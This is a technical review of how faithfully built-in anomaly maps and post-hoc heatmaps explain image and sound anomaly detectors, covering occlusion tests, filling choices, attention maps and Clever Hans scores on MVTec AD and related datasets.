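Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, tested whether ProtoPNet's maps would expose a planted shortcut. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic sign photographs. The trained classifier recognised every test stop sign with the square but only 6.5% of those without it, so it clearly relied on the square.

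None of the maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, although two seemed to touch it. Removing those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%. After retraining only the final layer, which weights the remaining eight prototypes, accuracy on those signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other prototypes had also encoded the square, although their maps had not shown it.

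Gautam and colleagues then replaced the enlargement with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the highest similarity value back from its cell through the network to the pixels. They tested this on a second classifier, trained with the square on half the stop signs. The new maps marked the square precisely for seven of the ten prototypes and more weakly for the rest, while the enlarged maps highlighted wider areas around it. So a post-hoc method located the evidence behind a built-in score better than the built-in map did.

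The opposite error also occurs: enlarged maps can make a sound classifier look biased. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that uses prototypes in a decision tree. In ProtoTree's enlarged maps, 35.4% of the prototypes seemed to lie on the background, with less than 5% of the highlighted pixels on the bird. With relevance propagation, the figure was 0.5%, a single prototype.

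To check which maps were right, Xu-Darme and colleagues erased the pixels each map ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how far the similarity to the prototype fell. For ProtoTree's prototypes on bird photographs, the similarity stayed at 98% of its original value on average when they erased the pixels chosen by the enlarged map, and fell to 77% when they erased those chosen by relevance propagation. The gap was much smaller for ProtoPNet on photographs cropped to the bird, where even randomly chosen pixels are often relevant. They also found that ProtoPNet's code computes each cell's receptive field but never uses it.

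A third study took the opposite approach. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) drew the box that ProtoPNet would show a user and changed only pixels outside it, choosing the changes that would lower the similarity most. If the box contained all the evidence, these changes would not affect the similarity. But in one example the similarity dropped by 75%, and in others the box moved to another part of the photograph.

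These changes are adversarial, so they show what pixels outside the box can do, not how much they usually contribute. Still, as one would expect, classifiers built on VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field than a ResNet, did better. Sacha and colleagues also made the maps more robust through training. They passed each photograph through the network twice, masking everything outside the highlighted region the second time, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. This added about 40% to the training time.

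### Why transformers weaken the link further

A convolutional network has a receptive field that can be calculated, but a vision transformer has no useful equivalent, because each of its blocks uses self-attention, an operation that lets every patch take in information from every other patch. After a few blocks, the vector at the position of a scratch also carries information about the rest of the nut, and the vector for a clean patch may carry information about the scratch.

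Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured the consequences for classifiers that explain a decision by crediting evidence to parts of an image. They first passed each part through the network without the other patches. Some designs had never been given isolated parts, so for a fairer test they then retrained the last blocks under the same restriction. Separately, they painted over each part with the mean colour and recorded how much of its evidence the classifier still credited to it. The table gives results for four classifiers on a standard set of bird photographs.

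| Classifier | Accuracy | Parts isolated | Isolated and retrained | Evidence left after painting over the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 11.6% |

SOP is the exception because it encodes groups of patches separately. In the other designs, most of the evidence credited to a wing or beak remained after that part was removed. Across all five part-based designs without such separation, 62% to 108% of the evidence remained, whether the part was replaced with the mean colour, blur or noise.

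Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a control that suggests attention is the cause. They compared a classifier that encodes each part in isolation with the same model using full attention. After a part was painted over, the isolated version kept 5.9% of that part's evidence, and the full-attention version kept 86.0%. Isolation lowered accuracy on birds by only 0.7 percentage points. It also made the explanations much better at predicting the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.34 or less for the earlier designs.

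They study classifiers, and an anomaly detector may behave differently. Evidence of a bird's species is spread over the whole bird, so attention has a lot of information to mix, whereas a scratch is local. The audit would also need adapting for a detector, because a painted-over patch is itself an anomaly. The detector would need a memory bank of patches encoded in isolation.

Some direct evidence from anomaly detection suggests leakage over short distances. *What Remains Normal?* (2026) starts from a detector with a memory bank of DINOv2 patch features from good products. It then expands the pool of candidate features to include patches of defective products that the masks mark as normal, without changing the network, the scoring or the number of stored features. Pixel-level average precision on MVTec AD rose from 0.733 to 0.770. Patches within two cells of a defect were enough for 95% of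 the gain.

The likely reason is that clean metal next to a scratch gets a different feature from clean metal on a good nut, so the detector scores it as abnormal. A second experiment supports this by inserting artificial defects into photographs of good products and keeping only neighbouring patches whose pixels did not change. These patches' features were more useful as references when taken from the altered photograph than from the original. Since the pixels were identical, only the surroundings can explain the difference.

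Adding such references lowered the scores of normal patches, and in all 15 categories it lowered them more next to defects than further away. In this detector, then, the leak mostly makes a bright region extend past the edge of the defect, so an inspector would still look in the right place. The experiment is less informative about faint influences that cross the whole image, because it measures only where the new references change the scores.

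Some developers try to reduce the mixing. *MRAD* (2026), a detector built on CLIP, changes the attention calculation so that each patch draws mainly on its local context, but keeps the standard version for features of the whole image. This encourages locality but doesn't guarantee it. Encoding each patch entirely alone would guarantee it, but a patch encoded that way can't reveal that a transistor leg is missing or that a nut is upside down.

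### From cells to colours

The last step is choosing the colours, which doesn't change the score. Suppose a good nut's values are exactly a tenth of those in the earlier four-cell map, at 0.50, 0.48, 0.10 and 0.09, so its score is also a tenth as large. If the software scales the colours to each map's own range, the two overlays are identical, with two bright cells on each nut. If it uses one range for both, the good nut's brightest cell reaches only 8% of the colour scale and its map looks blank.

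Scaling each map separately shows where the most unusual part of a photograph is, while a shared scale shows whether anything in it is unusual compared with other photographs. Both are valid, but a viewer who mistakes one for the other can misread the map.

Liznerski and colleagues scaled some maps separately and others together, choosing the settings for each figure to highlight different properties. They scaled each CIFAR-10 map separately, as they did for MVTec AD, but set the cut-off at the 85th percentile instead of the 97th, so about 15% of every picture appears in the strongest colour. For the photographs of horses with watermarks, they used the 99th percentile over a whole balanced test set.

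A shared colour scale can mislead too. One of their figures uses a single scale for all the MVTec AD categories, and the toothbrush maps appear as one huge red blob. The maps are good, with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.94, and adjusting the scale makes the right regions visible. The choice of scale affects neither the AUROC nor the score, because both are computed from the numbers behind the colours.

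Overlays could also show more clearly how the detector combines cell values into a score. Gautam and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's maps highlight everything a prototype responds to, although only the highest value enters the decision. PatchCore's overlays have the same mismatch. ProtoTree blanks out every cell except the highest before enlarging the map, so its picture at least matches the value the classifier uses. Marking the cell that set the score would be a simple addition for a detector that takes the maximum.

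### Is a built-in map harder to manipulate?

Liznerski and colleagues expect FCDD's map to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc heatmaps because the score is tied to the map. People can alter an image or a network so that a post-hoc heatmap changes while the output stays the same. FCDD's score is the sum of its map, so one might expect tampering with the map to change the score.

The link between the map and the score rules out some manipulations but not others. A summed score fixes the total of the 784 cells but not how that total is distributed among them. For example, a map with values 5.0, 4.8, 1.0 and 0.9 has the same sum as one with those values in reverse order, which puts the defect in the opposite corner. If the score is the maximum instead, an attacker has even more freedom, because every cell below the highest can take any value up to it.

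FCDD's limited receptive field probably offers more protection than the sum does. An attacker who alters the photograph can change a cell's value only by changing pixels within about 31 pixels of the cell's centre in each direction. Moving the bright region from one corner to another therefore requires changes in both corners. An attacker who can retrain the network has more options, such as teaching it to respond to a harmless texture.

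The conjecture appears largely untested for FCDD. The nearest evidence comes from prototype classifiers and counts against the general idea that built-in explanations resist manipulation. Sacha and colleagues showed that changes outside the highlighted region can weaken or move the highlighting.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) went further and changed the prototypes themselves, training ProtoViT to recognise bird species using prototypes taken from photographs of cars. Ordinary training with these prototypes reduced accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average, and a training procedure designed for the manipulation recovered about 9 of those points. The resulting classifier is reasonably accurate and justifies its decisions by comparing birds with cars. These comparisons are still part of the calculation that produces the label, but a person can learn almost nothing from them about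 why the bird got that label.

These classifiers keep only the highest similarity for each prototype and use features that draw on most of the image, so they lack both properties that might protect FCDD. Sacha and colleagues got better results with narrower receptive fields, which is a modest reason to think FCDD would hold up better. A proper test would try to move FCDD's bright cells away from a real defect without changing the score, and measure how much of the photograph had to change.

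## What do tests of faithfulness find when the two kinds of map are compared?

In tests of faithfulness so far, neither built-in maps nor post-hoc heatmaps have consistently done better. The results also depend on how the researchers changed the photograph, so the test needs explaining first.

### The occlusion test

An occlusion test replaces one region of a photograph, runs the detector again and records how far the anomaly score drops. The score should drop if the region contained what made the nut abnormal and the replacement looks normal. The tester repeats this for every region and compares the drops with the map.

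Suppose a scratched nut gets an anomaly score of 6.0, and a tester replaces each of four regions in turn with the same region of a good nut. The table compares the results with two maps.

| Region | Score after swap | Fall | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Rim | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Background | 6.0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Hole | 6.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

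Map A ranks the regions in the same order as the falls, so its rank correlation with them is 1. Map B ranks the rim first and has a rank correlation of 0.6.

Another version of the test swaps regions one after another, starting with the most highlighted, and keeps the earlier swaps in place. The first swap lowers the score to 2.5 with map A, but only to 5.6 with map B. Plotting the score as more regions are swapped gives a curve, whose average height is called the deletion AUC. A lower value means a more faithful map. For a classifier, the curve shows the probability of the predicted class, so the deletion AUC lies between 0 and 1.

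Swapping one region at a time can understate how much a region matters, especially when the detector's score is the maximum of its map, so a careful tester also swaps several regions together.

### What to put in the gap

Tests of classifiers often replace the removed region with black, grey or a blurred copy of it. This can fail for an anomaly detector, because a grey square on a metal nut is itself an anomaly and may raise the score.

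In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) divided each photograph into 8 by 8 blocks and replaced each removed block with the matching block from the most similar good photograph of the same product. This left seams where the two photographs met. To check whether the seams caused the effect, Lee also swapped regions of equal size, with similar seams, elsewhere on the product.

The choice of filling made a large difference. For 150 defective photographs from MVTec AD, Lee mapped the falls and compared the map with the masks. With the same model each time, blocks from good photographs gave a pixel-level AUROC of 0.632, an average of good photographs gave 0.568, blurring gave 0.524, and inpainting, in which software paints in plausible content, gave 0.514. A tester who used only blurring or inpainting could have concluded that the model's decisions hardly depended on the defects.

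Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that the choice of filling can also reverse a ranking of maps. They trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns in pictures that show which chips on a semiconductor wafer failed. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for three of the classifiers and used attention rollout for the fourth, a vision transformer. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the decision. The table gives the deletion AUC with two fillings.

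| Classifier and map | Filled with zeros | Filled with blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout looks by far the most faithful when the test fills regions with zeros. When the test blurs them instead, it drops to third and the ResNet's heatmap comes first. Zero stands for the background in these wafer pictures, so filling with zeros removes the failed chips completely. Blurring mixes them with their neighbours and can leave part of a compact defect visible. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, map and filling, and that a heatmap method has no fixed rank.

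### Controls, and FCDD's "centered blobs"

A map can also agree with the masks for reasons unrelated to the photograph. Most products in MVTec AD sit in the middle of the picture, and so do many of their defects. Lee measured how well a fixed blob at the centre of every picture matches the masks, computing the pixel-level AUROC within each defective image and averaging the results. This "centre prior" scored 0.760 on MVTec AD and 0.824 on VisA, so a map with an AUROC of 0.75 does worse than a blob that ignores the photograph.

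Another control uses the map of a different photograph of the same product. If that map matches the mask just as well, the original map reflects the product's usual layout and not the particular item photographed. This control should expose the Grad-CAM heatmaps that Jia and colleagues got from their ResNet, which showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the type of defect. The rank correlation between the heatmaps and the defects was 0.037, although the classifier worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

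Liznerski and colleagues' comparison of FCDD with gradient heatmaps had no such controls. They trained detectors with airplanes as the normal class and showed FCDD's maps beside gradient heatmaps of the hypersphere classifier and an autoencoder's error maps. They described the gradient heatmaps as mostly "centered blobs" and not useful for explaining. They judged this by eye, after blurring the competing heatmaps with FCDD's Gaussian and adjusting the contrast for each method. They left out model-agnostic methods such as LIME, which they said performed poorly on this task.

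The gradient heatmaps also came from a different network from FCDD's, a hypersphere classifier with fully connected layers. The objects in these small photographs usually fill the middle, so the classifier's score may depend on a broad central area. In that case, a centred blob would be a faithful heatmap of a detector that doesn't localise anything. The gradient could equally well have failed to show what the classifier used. The pictures can't distinguish between these explanations, but an occlusion test on the hypersphere classifier could.

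In the same comparison, the autoencoder's maps looked reasonable to Liznerski and colleagues, even though its average image-level AUROC on these photographs was only 0.59, barely better than chance.

### Error maps and gradient heatmaps of one autoencoder

Autoencoders allow a fairer comparison, because a researcher can compute both the built-in error map and gradient heatmaps for the same score.

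*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* compares the two kinds of map on sound recordings from a wood planer, a machine that smooths boards. The researchers converted each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other. They trained a standard autoencoder and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of the picture. For each, they computed the error map and five post-hoc heatmaps: saliency (a plain gradient), SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, GradSHAP (similar to integrated gradients, but with random baselines), and Grad-CAM.

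The faithfulness score is the fraction by which the total error falls when the reconstruction replaces the highlighted parts. For instance, if the error drops from 0.50 to 0.20, the score is 0.6. Plausibility was measured by whether the peaks of each map fell within the seconds that people had marked as anomalous in 46 recordings.

The masked autoencoder's error map was the most faithful when only the most highlighted 2% to 5% counted. Integrated gradients and GradSHAP were also fairly faithful, but their peaks matched the marked seconds less precisely. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad located the anomalies well, and Grad-CAM did worst overall. The error map matched the marked seconds best for the standard autoencoder, with an F-score of 0.55, but the plain gradient matched them best for the masked one.

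This is the most direct evidence for a built-in map, but the test favours error maps because it fills the replaced parts with the reconstruction. One version also replaces only the seconds that people had marked as anomalous. In that version, if the score depends on a noise elsewhere in the recording, a map that finds the noise gets no credit, so the test measures plausibility as well as faithfulness.

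The masked autoencoder's maps did better on both measures across all six methods, but it did not detect anomalies any better than the standard autoencoder. Its average AUROC over five training runs was 0.864, compared with 0.885 for the standard one, a difference well within the spread between runs.

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, ran into the same kind of bias from another direction. Their detector turns a machine's sound into a vector and measures its distance from normal sounds, so it has no built-in map. They removed one of five frequency bands at a time and compared the change in the score with the average relevance that each heatmap gave the band. Over 14 types of machine, the mean rank correlations were:

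| Heatmap | Rank correlation with the effect of removing a band |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 |

Occlusion heatmaps are made by blanking out patches and recording the change in output, which is almost the same procedure as the test. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives occlusion an advantage. Results also differ widely between machines, which the averages don't show. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.922 for a toy car and −0.253 for a toy train, so a developer who checked Grad-CAM on one machine would learn little about its reliability on another.

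They also describe retraining the detector after removing each band. A retrained detector can learn to do without the missing band, so the change in its score doesn't show exactly what the original detector relied on.

### A heatmap that repeats the error map

Some comparisons between the two kinds of map turn out to compare the same thing. In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) studied a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained with a second network that pushes the rebuilt images to look realistic. They trained it on images of defect-free hazelnuts and screws from MVTec AD. Its anomaly score is the largest reconstruction error at any pixel.

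They then applied LIME and SHAP, two general-purpose attribution methods. LIME divides the picture into about 100 patches, alters random subsets of them and fits a linear model of the effect. SHAP gives each region its average effect over many combinations of alterations. They altered a patch by replacing it with its reconstruction, and measured the effect as the mean squared difference between the altered picture and the original.

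With $N$ pixel values in the picture and $E_i$ for the total squared reconstruction error in patch $i$, that difference is

$$f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{replaced}}E_i .$$

Each replaced patch contributes its own error, and unchanged patches contribute nothing. The function is linear, so LIME recovers $E_i/N$ for each patch, up to a sign. Its heatmap is the squared error map summed within each patch, and computing it doesn't require running the network again. The same is true of SHAP if it explains the same function, as the description suggests.

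The heatmaps also explain the sum of the squared pixel errors, while the detector's score is the largest single error. Suppose a scratch covers 10 pixels with an error of 0.6 each, and a blurry edge fills a patch of 160 pixels with an error of 0.2 each. The scratch sets the score at 0.6, but the heatmap marks the edge more strongly because the edge's squared errors add up to 6.4, against 3.6 for the scratch.

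Rashid and colleagues found four screws that the detector had correctly flagged but whose heatmaps were brightest away from the defect. They conclude that a detector can flag a part for the wrong reason and that the error map alone may not reveal this. The detector could well be flagging parts for the wrong reason, since blurry edges do raise reconstruction errors. But the heatmaps can't support the claim about the error map, because they contain no information beyond the reconstruction error.

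The heatmaps were evaluated only against the masks, which measures plausibility. The cut-off for each image was also chosen to make the heatmap overlap the mask as much as possible, which a factory without masks can't do.

### Does a map closer to the model's own workings do better?

Jia and colleagues tested the general idea behind built-in maps, but on classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. They hypothesised that a map is more faithful when it is computed directly from the quantities the model uses to reach its decision. Attention rollout, for example, uses a transformer's attention weights directly, while Grad-CAM estimates importance from gradients. Neither is a fully built-in map, because the classifier doesn't compute its prediction from the finished map.

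The wafer results with zero filling supported the hypothesis, but RISE, which treats the model as a black box, did better still. It runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model confident. Its deletion AUC was between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four classifiers. RISE has the same advantage as the occlusion heatmaps for sound, since it also works by blanking out parts of the picture.

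They then trained the same four types of network on MVTec AD to tell good products from defective ones, and evaluated the maps on 200 pictures of defective products. The table shows the deletion AUC and how much the maps overlap with the masks, measured as intersection over union, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Classifier and map | Deletion AUC | Overlap with masks | Deletion AUC of RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
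| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.133 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.709 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.141 | 0.938 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.244 | 0.656 |

Among the classifiers' own maps, attention rollout now agrees best with the masks but does worst on the deletion test. A factory that chose a map by its overlap with the masks would pick the one that looks least faithful on this test. But the comparison spans four different classifiers, each trained once, so part of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the maps.

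RISE also went from best to worst for three of the four, and making its masks finer didn't help. The filling used for removed areas is a likely cause. A blanked-out patch on a product can look like damage, so the classifier may keep predicting "defective" no matter how much of the real defect the tester removes. That would keep the deletion AUC close to 1, as it is for DenseNet-121. Jia and colleagues did not try other fillings on these images.

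### Attention read as an anomaly map

Newer inspection systems can use a multimodal model, which takes both images and text and needs no training on the product being inspected. Clef-flash, which Cloudflare released in 2026, takes a picture and a question about it and outputs a probability for each possible answer. A large network, the backbone, processes the picture and question, and a small network on top of it, the head, computes the probabilities.

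The head uses attention, which gives every position of the input a weight. Because the backbone divides the picture into 16 by 16 cells, the weights can be laid out as a grid that looks like an anomaly map. People often read attention this way in models that generate text. Like a built-in map, the weights come from the calculation that produces the answer, but the answer need not depend on them much.

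Lee tested this on MVTec AD by asking Clef-flash whether each product had a visible defect. Clef-flash had seen no pictures of the product beforehand, unless MVTec AD was in its training data, which Cloudflare has not published. Its image-level AUROC averaged 0.924, but it was 0.517 for pills and averaged 0.668 on MVTec AD 2.

The head's attention did not mark the defects. The table gives the average pixel-level AUROC within each defective image.

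| Map | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Head's attention | 0.391 |
| Head's attention for another photograph of the same product | 0.561 |
| Centre prior | 0.760 |
| Backbone's attention | 0.863 |
| Comparison of the backbone's states with 60 good photographs | 0.897 |
| PatchCore with 16 good photographs | 0.978 |

A value below 0.5 means that pixels on the defect tend to get less attention than pixels elsewhere. The head wasn't simply favouring the background, because the value within the product was even lower (0.289). The pattern held clearly for 8 of the 15 categories and was reversed for one. A larger model in the same family scored 0.549, no better than its own map for a different photograph. So inverting the map wouldn't give a reliable anomaly map either.

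Lee then hid all 256 picture cells from the head's attention. The AUROC stayed the same, and no decision changed. By the time the head runs, the backbone has already collected the relevant information from the picture in a few summary vectors, and the head's decisions depend mainly on those. The parts of the picture that the head's attention highlights therefore can't be the reason for the answer.

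However, the decision does depend on the defects. When Lee replaced every block that contained part of a defect with blocks from a good photograph, the model no longer detected 76.2% of the defects it had detected before. Replacing the same number of other blocks, chosen at random, had this effect on 3.4%. Pasting defects into good photographs also pushed the model towards "defective" much more than pasting in normal blocks from another good photograph.

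These results are averages over images and don't hold equally for every product. When Lee replaced one block at a time, defect blocks mattered more than other blocks overall, but the effect was reversed for cables and grids and by far the largest for leather. Lee also notes that the model may react to any foreign pattern, defect or not.

The backbone's attention looks much better, but it depends on the question. With the standard inspection request, it scored 0.862 on the images used for this experiment. When Lee kept the rest of the request but asked only whether the image showed the product, the score fell to 0.708. It fell to 0.613 when the question was whether the image was in colour. Both scores are below the centre prior. Without the surrounding inspection text, the scores for the same two questions were 0.271 and 0.314. So a map that marks the scratch under one wording may avoid it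 under another in the same photograph.

### A trained map that looks right

Lee also tried to repair the head's attention by training the head on pictures of good products from VisA with artificial defects pasted in, like those of CutPaste. The training rewarded the head for detecting the defects and for directing its attention to the pasted area. On MVTec AD, which was not used in this training, the attention's AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.896. Without the reward for attention, it reached only 0.619. The image-level AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.04 over three training runs.

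To test whether the better map was also more faithful, Lee replaced each picture's 64 blocks one at a time and compared the resulting drops in score with the map. The rank correlation was 0.002 for this map, −0.016 for the original head's attention and 0.030 for the backbone's. Training had made the map far more plausible, but the map still did not track the decision.

The head's attention in Clef-flash contributes almost nothing to the answer, unlike FCDD's map, whose values add up to the score. Training can therefore move the attention onto the defects without changing what the answer depends on.

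The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, however. The falls locate the defect only roughly, with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.630 when laid out as a map. If a defect covers 4 of the 64 blocks, even a map marking exactly those blocks would have a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with falls this rough. Because no plausible map could have scored much higher, the test can't clearly distinguish the backbone's attention from a good map. The evidence against the original head's attention is much stronger, because hiding the picture from it changed nothing.

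Lee also asked the model directly, with a yes-or-no question for each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. The cell with the highest probability overlapped the defect in 78.4% of pictures, compared with 60.3% for always choosing the middle cell. The answers locate the defect only roughly, but the extra questions take just about 0.16 seconds per picture.

### The comparison that is missing

A brief search found no occlusion test that compares the built-in map of FCDD, PaDiM or PatchCore with an attribution heatmap of the same detector. The closest results come from other kinds of model and are mixed.

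Among image models, the closest are the prototype classifiers that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested. Both post-hoc methods, SmoothGrad and relevance propagation, did better than the enlarged map in all five combinations of model and dataset. For ProtoPNet on photographs of cars, deleting up to 2% of the pixels in the order given by the enlarged map left the similarity to the prototype at 88% of its original value on average. Using SmoothGrad's order lowered it to 71%, and using relevance propagation's order lowered it to 68%.

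One comparison of built-in and post-hoc explanations for the same anomaly detector uses tables of data instead of images. *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching*, a bachelor's thesis by Szekeres-Kovács (2026), studies a detector whose score is the length of an error vector with one component per table column. The components serve as the built-in explanation, and SHAP provides the post-hoc one. On data about forests, both ranked elevation as the most important column. On data about celebrities' faces, where baldness was the anomaly, their top ten columns had only two in common.

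Some disagreement is expected, because each component of the error can depend on every column, just as each pixel an autoencoder reconstructs can depend on the whole image. The thesis measures agreement between the two explanations, so it doesn't show which is more faithful.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run on PatchCore. A tester could compute its built-in map and a relevance-propagation heatmap for the same defective photographs, replace the regions each one highlights with matching regions from good photographs, and measure how far the anomaly score falls. The good photographs should not be ones in PatchCore's memory bank, because their patches would match stored features almost exactly and could exaggerate the fall. The centre prior and the map of another photograph would serve as controls. PatchCore took about 0.01 seconds per picture on Lee's computer, so scoring a photograph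 64 times, with a different block replaced each time, would take less than a second.

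## When do maps reveal that a detector relies on the wrong feature?

Both built-in and post-hoc maps have revealed detectors that gave abnormal images a high score for the wrong reason. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment with FCDD's built-in map and one study of three older detectors, and both need careful interpretation.

### Watermarks on horse photographs

The ordinary classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, or watermark, learned to do so from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD with that collection's horse photographs as the anomalies and ImageNet photographs as the normal images. They reversed the usual roles so that a detector working properly would highlight horses, and highlighting anything else would reveal a shortcut.

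On some photographs, the map was bright on the watermark and dim elsewhere, including on the horse. The detector also gave high values to bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses jump over bars or stand in fenced areas. FCDD's training objective doesn't distinguish a horse from an object that often appears alongside one.

FCDD's small receptive field makes the bright corner fairly strong evidence, because a cell there can't be responding to a horse in the middle.

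It is less clear how much of the score came from the watermark. The score is the sum of 784 cells, so a large faint area can outweigh a small bright one. If the watermark raises 10 cells to 3.0 and the horse raises 300 cells to 0.2, the watermark gets the strongest colour but contributes only 30 points, while the horse contributes 60. Adding up the cells in the corner would have settled this, but Liznerski and colleagues present pictures without totals. They also picked the watermark examples to illustrate the effect, and they don't say how many watermarked photographs produced such a map.

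They also didn't remove the watermark and score the photographs again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for the ordinary classifier in which they had found the same shortcut. Removing the watermark significantly weakened that classifier's evidence for "horse", but hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use a watermark that is in its training data. For FCDD, removing the watermark would almost certainly lower the values of the cells in the corner, but it would be more useful to know whether a horse without a watermark still scores higher than a normal image.

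The experiment also differs from ordinary anomaly detection because FCDD was trained on photographs labelled as anomalies, much as a two-class classifier would be. The result is most relevant to a factory that adds some real defects to the training set. If an inspector had put a sticker next to each of those defects, FCDD could learn to detect stickers, and its map would probably highlight them.

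### Subtracting the map's accuracy from the detector's

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) looked for reliance on the wrong features in three detectors trained on normal images: kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector built on a pretrained network. They also used some anomalies to tune the last layer of one of the detectors. They computed heatmaps for all three with layer-wise relevance propagation.

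The study used two datasets that record where each anomaly is, MVTec AD and MNIST-C. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, for example by blurring them or adding stripes, and the altered pixels serve as the anomaly mask.

For each detector and category, they calculated a Clever Hans score:

$$\text{Clever Hans score}=\text{AUROC}-\frac{\sum_i R_i^+M_i}{\lVert R^+\rVert\,\lVert M\rVert}.$$

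Here $R^+$ is the heatmap with negative values replaced by zero, and $M$ is the mask. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap. For example, if a four-pixel image has its defect on the first pixel, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a heatmap of (3, 0, 4, 0) gives a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6. With an AUROC of 0.95, the Clever Hans score is then 0.35, or 35 on the percentage scale that Kauffmann and colleagues use.

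A high score means the detector ranks images well but its heatmap matches the masks poorly. The table gives the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec AD. The similarities can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Similarity to masks | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Kernel density | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |
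| Kernel density | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 8.2 | 66.4 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 23.7 | 64.8 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

Scores on MNIST-C were lower. The highest was 59.7, for the deep detector on digits with added stripes.

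### Wood grain, a bottle's rim and a zipper's border

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these errors come more from the detectors' structure than from the data. For each detector, they give a separate reason and show a picture from one of its highest-scoring categories.

**Kernel density estimation.** The heatmap for a piece of wood with small holes in it mostly highlights the grain. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the large number of pixels. Distances between images with very many pixels tend to become similar, so the soft minimum over the training images behaves much like an average over them. The average squared distance is

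$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2=\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $N$ training images. In effect, the detector compares each board with an average board. Since the grain runs differently in every board, the average is nearly smooth, and the grain of any real board counts as a deviation.

Suppose the grain differs from the average by 0.2 on half of the pixels, and a hole differs by 0.8 on 1% of them. Per 100 pixels, the grain adds 50 × 0.2² = 2.0 to the score and the hole adds 1 × 0.8² = 0.64. The grain accounts for 76% of the score, and photographing more good boards would only make the average smoother.

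This explains why the grain dominates the heatmap, but not why the detector ranks boards so well. In this example, a good board would score 2.0 and the board with the hole 2.64. If the grain added about the same amount to every board's score, the hole alone would separate the defective boards from the good ones, and the detector would be right for a reasonable reason even though the heatmap was mostly grain.

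Ruff and colleagues suggest in their review that the grain did affect the ranking. They attribute the high AUROC to chance, because the detector happened to react more strongly to the grain in test images with defects. To reduce that reaction, they blurred the boards horizontally before measuring distances. The AUROC fell from 94.7 to 87, which they consider a more realistic estimate, and the average similarity to the masks rose from 0.34 to 0.38. We would expect the AUROC to fall if the grain had been helping. It could also have fallen because blurring made small defects harder to detect, although they say that the blur leaves the defects intact.

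**Autoencoder.** One photograph shows a bottle from above with a large contamination in the middle, but the heatmap highlights fine details around the outside of the bottle. When an image is unusual, the autoencoder's reconstruction can be far from any normal image, so the difference between the image and its reconstruction may have little to do with the defect. Here the autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal patterns near the rim.

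For an autoencoder, this heatmap is the same as the built-in squared error map. An engineer could therefore have seen the problem in the bottle example from the built-in map, without any attribution method.

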